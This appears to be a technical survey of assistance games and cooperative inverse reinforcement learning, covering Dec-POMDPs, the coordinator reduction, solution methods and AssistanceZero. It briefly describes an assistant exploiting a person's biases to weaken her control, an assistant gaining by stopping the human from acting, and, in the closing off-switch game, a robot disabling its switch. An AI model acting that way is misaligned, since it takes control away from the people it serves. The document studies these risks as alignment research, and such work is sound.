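De Peuter and Kaski argue that advice is fairly safe because people can reject bad suggestions, but they warn that an assistant with a good model of a person's biases could exploit those biases to weaken her control.

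## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a single POMDP

If a person chooses her actions based on how the assistant will respond, she is a second decision maker rather than part of the environment, and the problem becomes a Dec-POMDP. Dec-POMDPs are generally much harder to solve than POMDPs, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game can be reduced to an ordinary POMDP in which an imaginary planner chooses for both players.

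### Two players with different information

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2000, define a Dec-POMDP by these items:

- S, the set of states;
- Aⁱ, the set of actions for each player i;
- T(s, a¹, …, aᵐ, s′), the probability of moving from s to s′ when the m players take these actions;
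- R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), the expected reward, which all players share;
- Ωⁱ, the set of observations for each player i;
- O(s′, a¹, …, aᵐ, o¹, …, oᵐ), the probability that the players receive these observations.

Each player's policy maps that player's past observations to an action, and the aim is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. With one player, the model is a POMDP.

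With two players, a belief about the world is no longer enough to choose well. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two rescuers. A victim is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time and then enters a door. They earn 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other one. Suppose splitting up earns −20.

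A rescuer whose signal points right assigns probability 0.8 to the victim being on the right. Her best choice still depends on her partner's rule:

| Partner's rule | Value of entering right | Value of entering left |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | −0.4 | −13.6 |
| Always enter left | −20 | −6 |

So she has to consider what her partner may have seen and how he will act on it. In a longer problem, his actions may also depend on what he thinks she has seen, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on.

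With this penalty, the rescuers do best by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door, which earns 0 on average, compared with −0.4 if they both follow their signals. If splitting up earned −2 instead, following the signals would earn 5.36. A single planner who saw both signals would earn 6 in either case.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete for any fixed number of players, two or more, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Their proof encodes a tiling puzzle. The puzzle specifies the size of a square grid, a set of tile types, the type that must go in the top left corner, and which types may lie next to each other. The task is to decide whether the grid can be filled under these rules.

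In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, chance picks two squares, and each player sees only one of them. Each player then names a tile type for its own square. If the squares are the same, the two types must match, and if the squares are neighbours, the types must be allowed to lie next to each other. A player who sees the top left corner must name the required type. The reward is 0 if the answers obey these rules and −1 otherwise.

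A single player who saw both squares could name two types that go together. But neither player knows which square the other has, so they can guarantee earning 0 only if both answer from the same complete and correct tiling. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, 40 coin flips are enough to pick the two squares, but the tiling contains more than a million tiles. A small Dec-POMDP can therefore require a very large policy, because the hidden state only has to record how the two squares are related.

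Since P is smaller than NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues expect that any algorithm will need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exact methods for finite-horizon POMDPs need only exponential time.

### The coordinator

One way to look for a good pair of policies is to improve one player's policy while holding the other's fixed, then swap. This search can stop at a pair that isn't the best. If splitting up earns −20 and both rescuers follow their signals, neither can do better by changing only her own rule, even though they would earn more if both always went left.

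*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) instead introduces a coordinator that sees only the information all the players have. The coordinator doesn't see a rescuer's signal, so it gives her a decision rule, such as "enter the door your signal points to", which she applies herself. With two possible signals and two doors, each rescuer has four possible rules, so the coordinator can find the best pair by comparing all 16.

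Shared information reduces the number of options the coordinator must compare. Suppose two players each choose between two actions after seeing one shared yes-or-no signal and one private one. Each player has 2⁴ = 16 policies, which makes 256 pairs. Once the coordinator has seen the shared signal, each player's decision rule depends only on the private signal, so each player has 2² = 4 rules, which makes 16 pairs. Comparing these pairs for both values of the shared signal takes 32 comparisons instead of 256.

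Nayyar and colleagues prove that the same idea works over many steps if the players never forget what they have shared. The coordinator then faces a POMDP. The hidden state is the state of the world together with every player's private information, the action is a list of decision rules, and the observation is what the players have newly shared. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that earlier work had used variations of this approach for particular patterns of sharing, such as sharing after a delay.

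Dec-POMDPs remain hard to solve even with a coordinator, because it has so many decision rules to choose from. A player with |A| actions and k possible pieces of private information has |A|ᵏ decision rules. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three players, each with four actions and eight possible private observations, have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of rules in a single step. If the players share nothing, each player's private information is its whole history, so k grows exponentially with the number of steps.

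### The CIRL game

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, usually by assuming that she acts optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using it to build an assistant. First, a robot that learns someone wants coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible, as if she were alone, may not be teaching the robot well. It might be better to show the robot where the spare coffee is, or let it try the machine and make a bad cup.

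In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), both players earn the human's reward and both choose their policies. A CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where:

- S is the set of world states, which both players see;
- A^H and A^R are the actions of the human and the robot;
- T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′;
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters;
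- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, which both players earn;
- P₀(s, θ) is the prior over the initial state and the reward parameter, which both players know;
- γ is the discount factor.

At the start, chance draws s and θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the world state, act at the same time, and then see what the other did. Let h be the history of world states and actions up to the current step. The robot's policy π^R(h) uses only this history, while the human's policy π^H(h, θ) also uses θ. An optimal policy pair maximises the expected discounted reward. (A hidden-goal MDP is similar, except that the human's policy is fixed.)

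The definition does not require the human to teach. If she teaches under an optimal policy pair, she does so because teaching increases the reward she shares with the robot.

### The reduction

A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP in which the human sees everything the robot sees, and her only private information is θ, which never changes. The coordinator therefore knows exactly as much as the robot, and only the human needs a decision rule.

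Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that every CIRL game has a corresponding POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, in which a single agent can match the expected reward of any policy pair. That agent is the coordinator, and its POMDP works as follows:

- The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which starts with distribution P₀.
- An action is a pair (δ, a^R), where a^R is an action for the robot and δ is a decision rule that gives the human's action for every θ in Θ.
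- The world moves from s to s′ with probability T(s, δ(θ), a^R, s′), and θ stays the same.
- The reward is R(s, δ(θ), a^R; θ).
- The coordinator observes the human's action, δ(θ), and the new world state, s′.

To prove that the two problems are equivalent, we first show that the coordinator can copy any policy pair (π^H, π^R). After history h, it chooses a^R = π^R(h) and sets δ(θ) = π^H(h, θ) for every θ, so it does not need to know the true θ.

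The game and the POMDP both start from P₀. Suppose that at some step each combination of h and θ has the same probability in both. Given h and θ, the human and the robot take the same actions in both problems, so the rewards are the same and the next world state has the same distribution. The probabilities therefore also agree at the next step. By induction they agree at every step, so the two problems have the same expected discounted reward.

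Two players can also copy any policy of the coordinator. Such a policy gives a pair (δ, a^R) after each history. Both players know the history, so both can work out the pair. The robot then plays a^R, and the human, who knows θ, plays δ(θ). If the coordinator's policy also uses its earlier decision rules, the players can reconstruct them from the history one step at a time. For every h and θ, the players take the same actions as under the coordinator's policy, so the same induction shows that the expected rewards are equal.

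The proof assumes deterministic policies, but this does not change the optimal value. The value of a randomized policy pair is an average of the values of deterministic pairs, so at least one deterministic pair is at least as good.

Theorem 1 as stated covers only the first direction. Optimality also needs the second, which guarantees that two real players can earn whatever the coordinator earns. The first is not enough because a planner who could see θ could also copy every policy pair, but might do better than any of them. In the drinks example, this planner would serve the right drink immediately and earn 10, while an assistant that starts at p = 0.5 can earn only 5.88. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argues both directions.

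The earlier results about POMDPs apply to the coordinator. Its belief is a sufficient statistic, and it is uncertain only about θ because it observes s. The coordinator and the robot observe the same things, so they have the same belief, b, if the robot knows the decision rules. For each world state, the optimal value over a finite horizon is a convex, piecewise linear function of b.

The belief update is simple. After the human takes action a^H,

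b′(θ) = b(θ) / Z if δ(θ) = a^H, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new world state gives no further evidence, because T depends on the two actions and not on θ. The robot therefore learns by ruling out every θ for which the human would have done something else.

### Four easy misreadings

Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that some optimal policy pair "only depends on the current state" and the robot's belief. This is true of the robot's policy but not of the human's. If her action did not depend on θ, the robot could learn nothing about θ from it. The coordinator chooses δ using s and b, and the human then applies δ to θ. The thesis corrects the wording by making the human's policy a function of s, b and θ.

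The phrase "receive reward" is also confusing. Both players earn reward at every step, but the robot does not observe it. If it did, the coordinator would face a different POMDP with an extra observation.

As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the robot's belief depends on both the history and the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. In their block-building example, when she placed a block at the side, the probability of θ₁ rose from 0.25 to either 0.4 or 1, depending on what the robot assumed she would do for θ₂. If she would place a block at the side for either goal, the probability would stay at 0.25.

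The coordinator also chooses the human's decision rule, so it determines how much her action reveals. This is the main difference from the POMDP in the previous section, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP.

The theorem keeps the state space small but not the action space. The human has |A^H|^|Θ| possible decision rules, so the coordinator has |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| actions. The kitchen example of Malik and colleagues has two recipes and three ingredients, each with zero, one or two units prepared. This gives 27 × 2 = 54 hidden states. Each player can prepare one of the ingredients or do nothing, so the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 actions. (Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives 32, which does not match the formula.) With ten recipes there would be only 270 hidden states but more than 4 million actions. Malik and colleagues avoid this growth with a faster Bellman update.

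Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the complexity as exponentially lower than that of a general Dec-POMDP. For a horizon no longer than the input, this is correct for memory, because an algorithm can write a decision rule as a list of |Θ| actions and go through the rules and histories one at a time, using only polynomial memory. The algorithm may still take exponential time.

### Paperclips and staples

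Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-step game to show why a human who acts optimally may teach the robot. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The robot learns nothing after its own move, so it can average over θ. If its belief has mean m, its three options are worth 90(1 − m) for staples, 90m for paperclips and 50 for the mixture. It should therefore make the mixture when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

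Suppose first that the human maximises her own immediate reward, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when that is just as good. If the robot expects this behaviour and sees two staples, its belief about θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

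The human can do better against this robot. Her choice also determines what the robot makes, so she is really choosing between the following totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward | Best when θ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | below 41/92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | between 41/92 and 51/92 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | above 51/92 |

She is indifferent between staples and the mixture when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the other boundary is 51/92, or about 0.554.

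If θ = 0.49, the human would earn 1.02 by making two staples and 1 by making one of each. She gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but this teaches the robot to make 50 of each instead of 90 staples. The robot's output is then worth 50 rather than 45.9, a gain of 4.1.

The robot has no reason to change its policy. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, so 90 staples are still best, and one of each still gives θ a mean of 0.5. Each player's policy is a best response to the other's. The expert demonstration is not a best response to the robot that expects it, so that pair of policies is not optimal.

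Averaged over θ, the expert pair earns 69 and the teaching pair about 69.27. The difference is small because teaching changes the human's action for only about 11% of the values of θ. But a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28, so teaching achieves nearly all of the possible gain.

The example also shows why it matters that the robot can't see the reward. Two staples earn 2(1 − θ), so a robot that saw this reward could calculate θ exactly. The human could then make whatever she preferred, and the robot would still learn θ.

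### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger problem. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode. The robot then starts from a random square and moves by itself. The reward in each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features based on the distance to certain points, and θ is the list of weights.

The robot estimates θ with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that routes with higher rewards are more likely but not certain. It then maximises the reward it has inferred. The expert human chooses the route with the highest reward. The teaching human chooses the route τ that maximises

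φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the route, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ, and η sets how much weight teaching gets. This is only an approximation to the best response, which would be expensive to compute.

In one illustration, the expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The teacher also visits a second area with high rewards, so the robot infers a more accurate map of the rewards.

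The researchers drew 500 random reward parameters and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. They measured the robot's regret, which is the reward it loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The thesis reports these averages:

| Number of features | Regret after expert demonstration | Regret after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

With 10 features, teaching reduced the regret by almost three quarters, but the distance between the inferred and the true reward fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot still had a poor estimate of the reward, but it made much better choices.

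A further test varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate level. The robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts the same route for many values of θ, so the human cannot show which value is correct.

These results are good evidence that expert demonstrations are a poor way to teach this robot. They are weaker evidence about human teachers, because the simulated teacher knew how the robot would learn and could calculate its route accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that experienced users will learn to give such demonstrations, but the experiment did not test that.

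### Who chooses the policy pair?

The most serious objection to the reduction is that it lets one planner choose both policies, although a designer can program only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players is clearly infeasible. They describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They suggest that computing this pair could still help to train people as better teachers, and they leave how two independent players find matching policies to future work.

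Matching is a problem because a game can have several optimal pairs of policies. When splitting up earns −20, it is optimal for both rescuers to always go left, or for both to always go right. But if one always goes left and the other always goes right, they earn −20 every time, even though each is following half of an optimal pair. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents from separate training runs can fail together in the same way, even though each does perfectly with the partner it trained with.

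Players can also settle on a pair of policies that isn't optimal. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives an example in which a human demonstrates a route to a robot that will later have to choose between a place with lava and one without. The demonstration can't show directly whether she likes or dislikes lava, but there are several equally good routes. If she picks one at random, the robot should ignore which one she picked, and if the robot ignores it, she has no reason to choose differently. They would do better if one route meant "lava is good" and another meant "lava is bad". But the opposite code would work just as well, and if the robot assumed the opposite code from hers, it would choose lava exactly when she wanted to avoid it.

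Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that the human and robot can use ordinary behaviour to choose a code. They begin with a human who acts as if she were alone and a robot that expects this but sometimes makes mistakes. They then calculate how a human should act with that robot, and how a second robot should interpret this human. In the block-building example, a side block comes to mean θ₁ and a top block θ₂. They prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair if every goal has its own actions and signalling loses no reward. The paperclip game does not meet the second condition, because a human with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to signal.

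Both players still have to reason from the same starting point and for the same number of steps. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects teaching gives the human more control even if its model of her is wrong. One can check this by calculating the expected rewards in their example, again with a prior of 0.25 on θ₁:

| | Robot expects her to act as if alone | Robot expects her to teach |
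|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Human teaches | 1.5 | 2 |

They are right about control, since a human who wants θ₁ can get it only from the robot that expects teaching. But she benefits fully only if she knows the code. If she wants θ₂ and acts as if she were alone, she places a block at the side half the time, and the robot that expects teaching interprets this as a request for θ₁. The loss is larger when θ₁ is rare. If the prior on θ₁ is 0.01, a human who does not teach gets an expected reward of 1.98 with the first robot and 1.01 with the robot that expects teaching.

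Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who learn to coordinate over many rounds. The human runs the coordinator's calculation herself, follows her half of the resulting plan and rarely changes plans. The assistant learns separately which response earns the most for each action she can take, and it adapts when she changes her plan. With no prior agreement, their average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They can reach this level faster if they agree on a code beforehand.

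This result removes the need for an agreement, but it applies to a different game, in which the assistant sees the reward, the human follows a specified learning algorithm, and any changes in her preference are independent of the players' actions.

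## Solving assistance games, and the limits on efficient methods

The coordinator's POMDP has few states but many actions, because each action includes a decision rule with a move for every possible θ. If the human and the robot have 3 actions each, the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 actions when θ can be one of two recipes and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 when it can be one of six. Malik and colleagues found a way to plan with only the robot's 3 actions, without losing any reward.

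### Removing the human's decision rules

Take any conditional plan for the robot. It consists of an action a^R now and a further plan v(a^H) for each action the human may take. Value iteration works backwards from the end, so it has already computed the alpha vectors of these further plans. The human knows both the world state x and θ, so the matching entries of these vectors give the value of each of her actions:

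Q(a^H) = R(x, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ · Σ T(x, a^H, a^R, x′) · α′(x′, θ), where the sum is over next world states x′ and α′ is the alpha vector of v(a^H).

A rational human takes the action with the highest value, so the alpha vector of the whole plan is

α(x, θ) = max over a^H of Q(a^H).

This is the modified Bellman update. It preserves optimality because the coordinator's expected reward is a sum over θ, weighted by the belief b(θ), and the term for each θ depends only on what the human does for that θ. Maximising each term separately therefore maximises the sum. The weights don't change which action is best in each term, so for a given robot plan the same decision rule is best at every belief.

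This accounts for the effect of the human's action on the robot's belief, because v already specifies how the robot responds to each action. Choosing the best plan for the robot therefore includes choosing how it should interpret her actions.

The paperclip game shows the saving. Suppose θ can only be 0.2, 0.49 or 0.8, and the robot answers two staples with 90 staples, two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and one of each with 50 of each. The total rewards are:

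| θ | Human makes 2 staples | Human makes 1 of each | Human makes 2 paperclips | Entry in the alpha vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.6 | 51 | 18.4 | 73.6 |
| 0.49 | 46.9 | 51 | 45.1 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 18.4 | 51 | 73.6 | 73.6 |

The human has 3³ = 27 decision rules, but picking the largest number in each row finds the best one.

In 2018, Malik and colleagues tested the update on a two-ingredient version of their cooking game, in which each player has three actions. With three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in 0.31 seconds.

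They also added the update to point-based value iteration and POMCP. Their version of POMCP estimates the value of each human action separately for every θ and uses these estimates to choose the simulated human's moves. With four recipes and four ingredients, it earned an average reward of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP.

The faster method made it possible to examine how the players behave in larger games. In one, a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat, while the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Preparing bread would also help make the sandwich, but soup needs bread too, so it wouldn't show the robot which dish she wants. The players have four moves in two steps and the sandwich needs only three,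 so they can still finish it if she does nothing in the first step. In games of this kind, the optimal pair always made the right dish. When the human acted as if she were alone and the robot expected this, they failed up to half the time.

### Humans who make mistakes

The update also works for a human who doesn't always choose the best action, as long as her choice probabilities depend only on the values Q(a^H). The average over her actions then replaces the maximum:

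α(x, θ) = Σ P(a^H) · Q(a^H), where the sum is over her actions.

In the Boltzmann model, the human chooses action a^H with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(a^H)), so she makes fewer mistakes when β is larger. If θ is 0.49 in the paperclip game and β is 0.1, she makes one paperclip and one staple only 45% of the time, and the alpha vector's entry for that θ falls from 51 to 48.3. Unlike the human in a hidden-goal MDP, she still responds to the robot's plan, because a different plan would change her Q-values.

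Malik and colleagues then tested what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the human. They trained four robots, each expecting a different kind of human. The human either teaches or acts as if alone, and either makes mistakes or doesn't. They paired every robot with all four kinds of human in a game with four recipes. The table shows how often each kind of human got the right dish, averaged over the four robots.

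| | Human teaches | Human acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 94% | 70% |
| Makes mistakes | 91% | 41% |

In this game, most of the benefit came from having a human who taught, and little came from having a robot that expected to be taught. Three of the robots succeeded about 76% of the time on average, and the fourth, which expected a human who acts alone and makes mistakes, succeeded 66% of the time.

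A small pilot study suggests that people do teach. Twelve participants cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that did not. Ten preferred the first, but it was clearly more successful only with five recipes, the largest number tested. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. Ten of the participants had a technical background, and the researchers had told all twelve which robot expected teaching.

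### When one step is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games that are much easier to solve because the robot can learn the goal from a single human action. They start with a limit on what a robot can learn from an expert who acts as if alone. Suppose there are two possible goals and the expert takes an action that is optimal for both. If k actions are optimal for her true goal and m for the other, she takes this one with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. With a prior of b on the true goal, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of

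m · b / [m · b + k · (1 − b)].

This is below 1 whenever b is below 1, even if the expert never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it the inference ceiling. In their block-building example, a side block is the only good move for θ₁ but one of two good moves for θ₂, so k = 1, m = 2 and the ceiling is 2b / (1 + b). The ceiling equals one half when b = 1/3, so if the prior is any lower, a person who wants θ₁ can't get it from this robot, however rational she is.

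A human who takes the robot's response into account can break through the ceiling. Suppose the prior on θ₁ is 0.25 and the robot expects an expert who acts alone, but chooses its own moves by the Boltzmann model with β = 1. After a side block, it assigns probability 0.4 to θ₁ and adds another side block 40% of the time. After a top block, it is certain of θ₂ and adds a side block 88% of the time. The human can expect these rewards:

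| Goal | She places a side block | She places a top block |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| θ₂ | 1.20 | 1.76 |

She should place a side block for θ₁ and a top block for θ₂, so a second robot that expects this behaviour can identify either goal from one block.

This argument depends on the first robot making mistakes. If it made none, the human would earn 0 with either block when she wanted θ₁ and 2 with either block when she wanted θ₂, so she would have no reason to prefer one. If its mistakes are rare, the difference between the blocks is small. With β = 10, a side block is worth only 0.04 more than a top block when she wants θ₁, and a human who sometimes makes mistakes might not act on that.

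The calculation assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step on. QMDP makes the same assumption, which can leave an assistant waiting for information that never arrives. Here the human's action can supply that information, and the assumption holds if each goal has its own set of best teaching actions. If these actions also lose no reward, the pair earns as much as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can earn more than that, so the approximation solves the whole game optimally.

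Checking these conditions is quick. Once an algorithm has solved the game for each known goal, the check adds time proportional to |Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|. But the conditions are demanding, because the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. With three actions, she can't give each of six recipes its own signal in one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave the case where goals share a signal to future work, and they tested their method only on the block-building example.

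### The 63% limit

When there are more goals than human actions, some goals have to share an action, and the players need to choose which goals those are. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this choice is hard even in a game with one round. The human sees her preference θ and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They play this game T times, and θ may change between games.

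With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) policy pairs. For six preferences and three actions for each agent, this is 3⁶ × 3³ = 19,683.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned).

If α is 1, the players must match the best fixed pair. The guarantee in the previous section is for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and its learning algorithms run in polynomial time. With this α, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving this bound takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand.

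A small example helps explain the number 1 − 1/e. A person has six equally likely moods and two buttons that only send a signal. The assistant can cook three dishes. Dish A suits moods 1 to 3, dish B suits moods 4 to 6, and dish C suits moods 2 to 5. The assistant's policy assigns a dish to each button, and the person presses a button whose dish suits her mood, if there is one. The best policy uses A and B, which together suit every mood.

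A simple algorithm might first pick the dish that suits the most moods, then the dish that adds the most new ones. It would start with C, which suits four moods, and its second dish could add only one more, so it would satisfy the person five times out of six.

With k buttons, adding the best k dishes would always close the gap between the number of moods the algorithm has covered and the best possible number, so at least one of those dishes closes at least 1/k of the gap. Each choice therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of it. After k choices, the algorithm has covered at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible number of moods. This is 75% for two buttons and falls towards 1 − 1/e as k grows. Because a human action may also affect the reward directly, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more general method. It finds the best mixture of responses to each human action, then picks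 one response at random according to that mixture, and it guarantees the same fraction.

Choosing the dishes is an example of the maximum coverage problem, which asks for the k sets that together contain the most elements. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets cover all the elements from cases where no k sets cover more than slightly over 63% of them. Every maximum coverage problem can be written as a game like the one with the buttons, with elements as moods and sets as dishes.

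Suppose an efficient learning algorithm could guarantee more than 63% in every game. One could run it on randomly drawn moods and check how many moods each of its policy pairs covers. If some k dishes suit every mood, then with at least some fixed probability one of these pairs would cover clearly more than 63%. If no k dishes suit many more than 63% of the moods, no pair could do so. This check would be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and it might miss a "yes" but would never wrongly report one. RP is the class of problems that have such algorithms, so RP would equal NP. Nearly all researchers expect RP to be smaller than NP.

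The 63% guarantee also requires that the person's preferences do not depend on earlier play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider an opponent who chooses each preference after studying the players' past behaviour. With five preferences and four signals, the opponent can hold any pair of learners to an average reward of 0.5, while some fixed pair of strategies would have earned at least 0.8. Since 63% of 0.8 is slightly more than 0.5, no learning algorithm can give the guarantee against such an opponent.

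### Why the faster update does not break the limit

The exponential speedup in planning that Malik and colleagues achieved is consistent with the 63% limit. Their update, like the method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, removes the need to search over human policies. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, one can find the human's best action for each preference separately. In the game with six preferences and three actions per player, this leaves 27 assistant policies to compare instead of 19,683 pairs of human and assistant policies.

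The robot still needs a response to every human action, and these choices multiply. If the human and the robot each have 20 actions, the robot has 20²⁰ policies, or about 10²⁶. The number of plans also grows with each step of a longer game. With 3 actions each, the robot has 3 plans for one step, 3 × 3³ = 81 for two and 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323 for three. Malik and colleagues' theorem gives the saving in a single step of value iteration and does not limit the total number of plans. Discarding plans that are never best often helps, but unless RP = NP, no method can avoid the difficulty in every game.

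Adding goals therefore increases computation much less than adding human actions. With three buttons and 1,000 dishes, there are a billion policies to check, however many moods the person has. Similarly, in the cooking experiments, going from two recipes to six raised the new method's time only from 0.07 to 0.31 seconds, but adding a third ingredient, which gives each player one more action, raised it to five seconds. The standard method had not finished that problem after two hours.

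### AssistanceZero

Exact methods use alpha vectors, which have an entry for every goal, so they cannot handle the house-building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, which has more than 10^400 goals. The human and the assistant place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and only the human sees the house plan. A correct change earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect change earns −1. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given time. Laidlaw and colleagues use a fixed model of the human, which makes the assistant's problem a POMDP. They test the assistant on houses it did not see in training.

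Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. An untrained assistant usually places the wrong blocks, so under PPO it soon learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. In that version, the assistant was rewarded only for its own changes. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could make the changes itself.

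AssistanceZero instead trains the assistant to predict the goal and uses the predictions to plan. It extends AlphaZero, the algorithm that mastered chess and Go, with a recurrent neural network that takes the history so far and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the future reward;
- a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house;
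- a probability for each action the human might take next.

To choose a move, the program runs many simulations from the current history. At each step of a simulation, it selects an assistant action, favouring those that have led to high rewards, those to which the network assigns a high probability and those it has rarely tried. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and computes the new state of the grid. It then estimates the reward from the predicted goal. If a block has a 70% chance of being correct, placing it has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When the simulation reaches a new history, the program adds the network's estimate of future reward and updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, it chooses a move, favouring the actions it simulated most often.

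The search resembles POMCP but uses learned predictions instead of a simulator and particles. The predicted goal is a compressed belief, with ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations. It doesn't record connections between locations, such as a roof being either all stone or all wood. But the network makes new predictions after every simulated move, so the probability of stone elsewhere can rise after the human places one stone block.

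Only the human's action is evidence about the goal, so the program estimates the reward for the human's action using the predictions made after it, and the reward for the assistant's action using the predictions made before. This makes the estimates less noisy without changing their average.

Paired with a simulated human that imitates real players, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's place and break actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and used only the network's action probabilities. In a separate test, an assistant without a recurrent memory gave no help.

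For the study with real people, they trained the assistant with their model that combines imitation with planning, which builds at about the same speed as real players. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a network trained to imitate human players. They rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5:

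| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

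The imitation network was a fairly weak baseline. It first learned from 10,000 simulated games, but its examples of how to assist came from only nine games with a human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, because a single step or block is hard to judge on its own.

AssistanceZero has no guarantee like Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' 63% bound, and nobody knows how close its policy is to optimal. The model of the human stays fixed during training, so any teaching has to come from the people themselves.

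## The off-switch game as a value-of-information calculation

The cooking and house-building games take many steps. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has one round and one action whose value is in doubt. The action is worth U to the human, and she knows U. The robot knows only how likely each value of U is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which earns U.
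- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can wait. It tells the human what it plans to do, and she either allows the action, which earns U, or switches the robot off, which earns 0.

Both players earn the same reward. "Acting at once" covers anything that takes the decision away from the human, such as disabling the switch.

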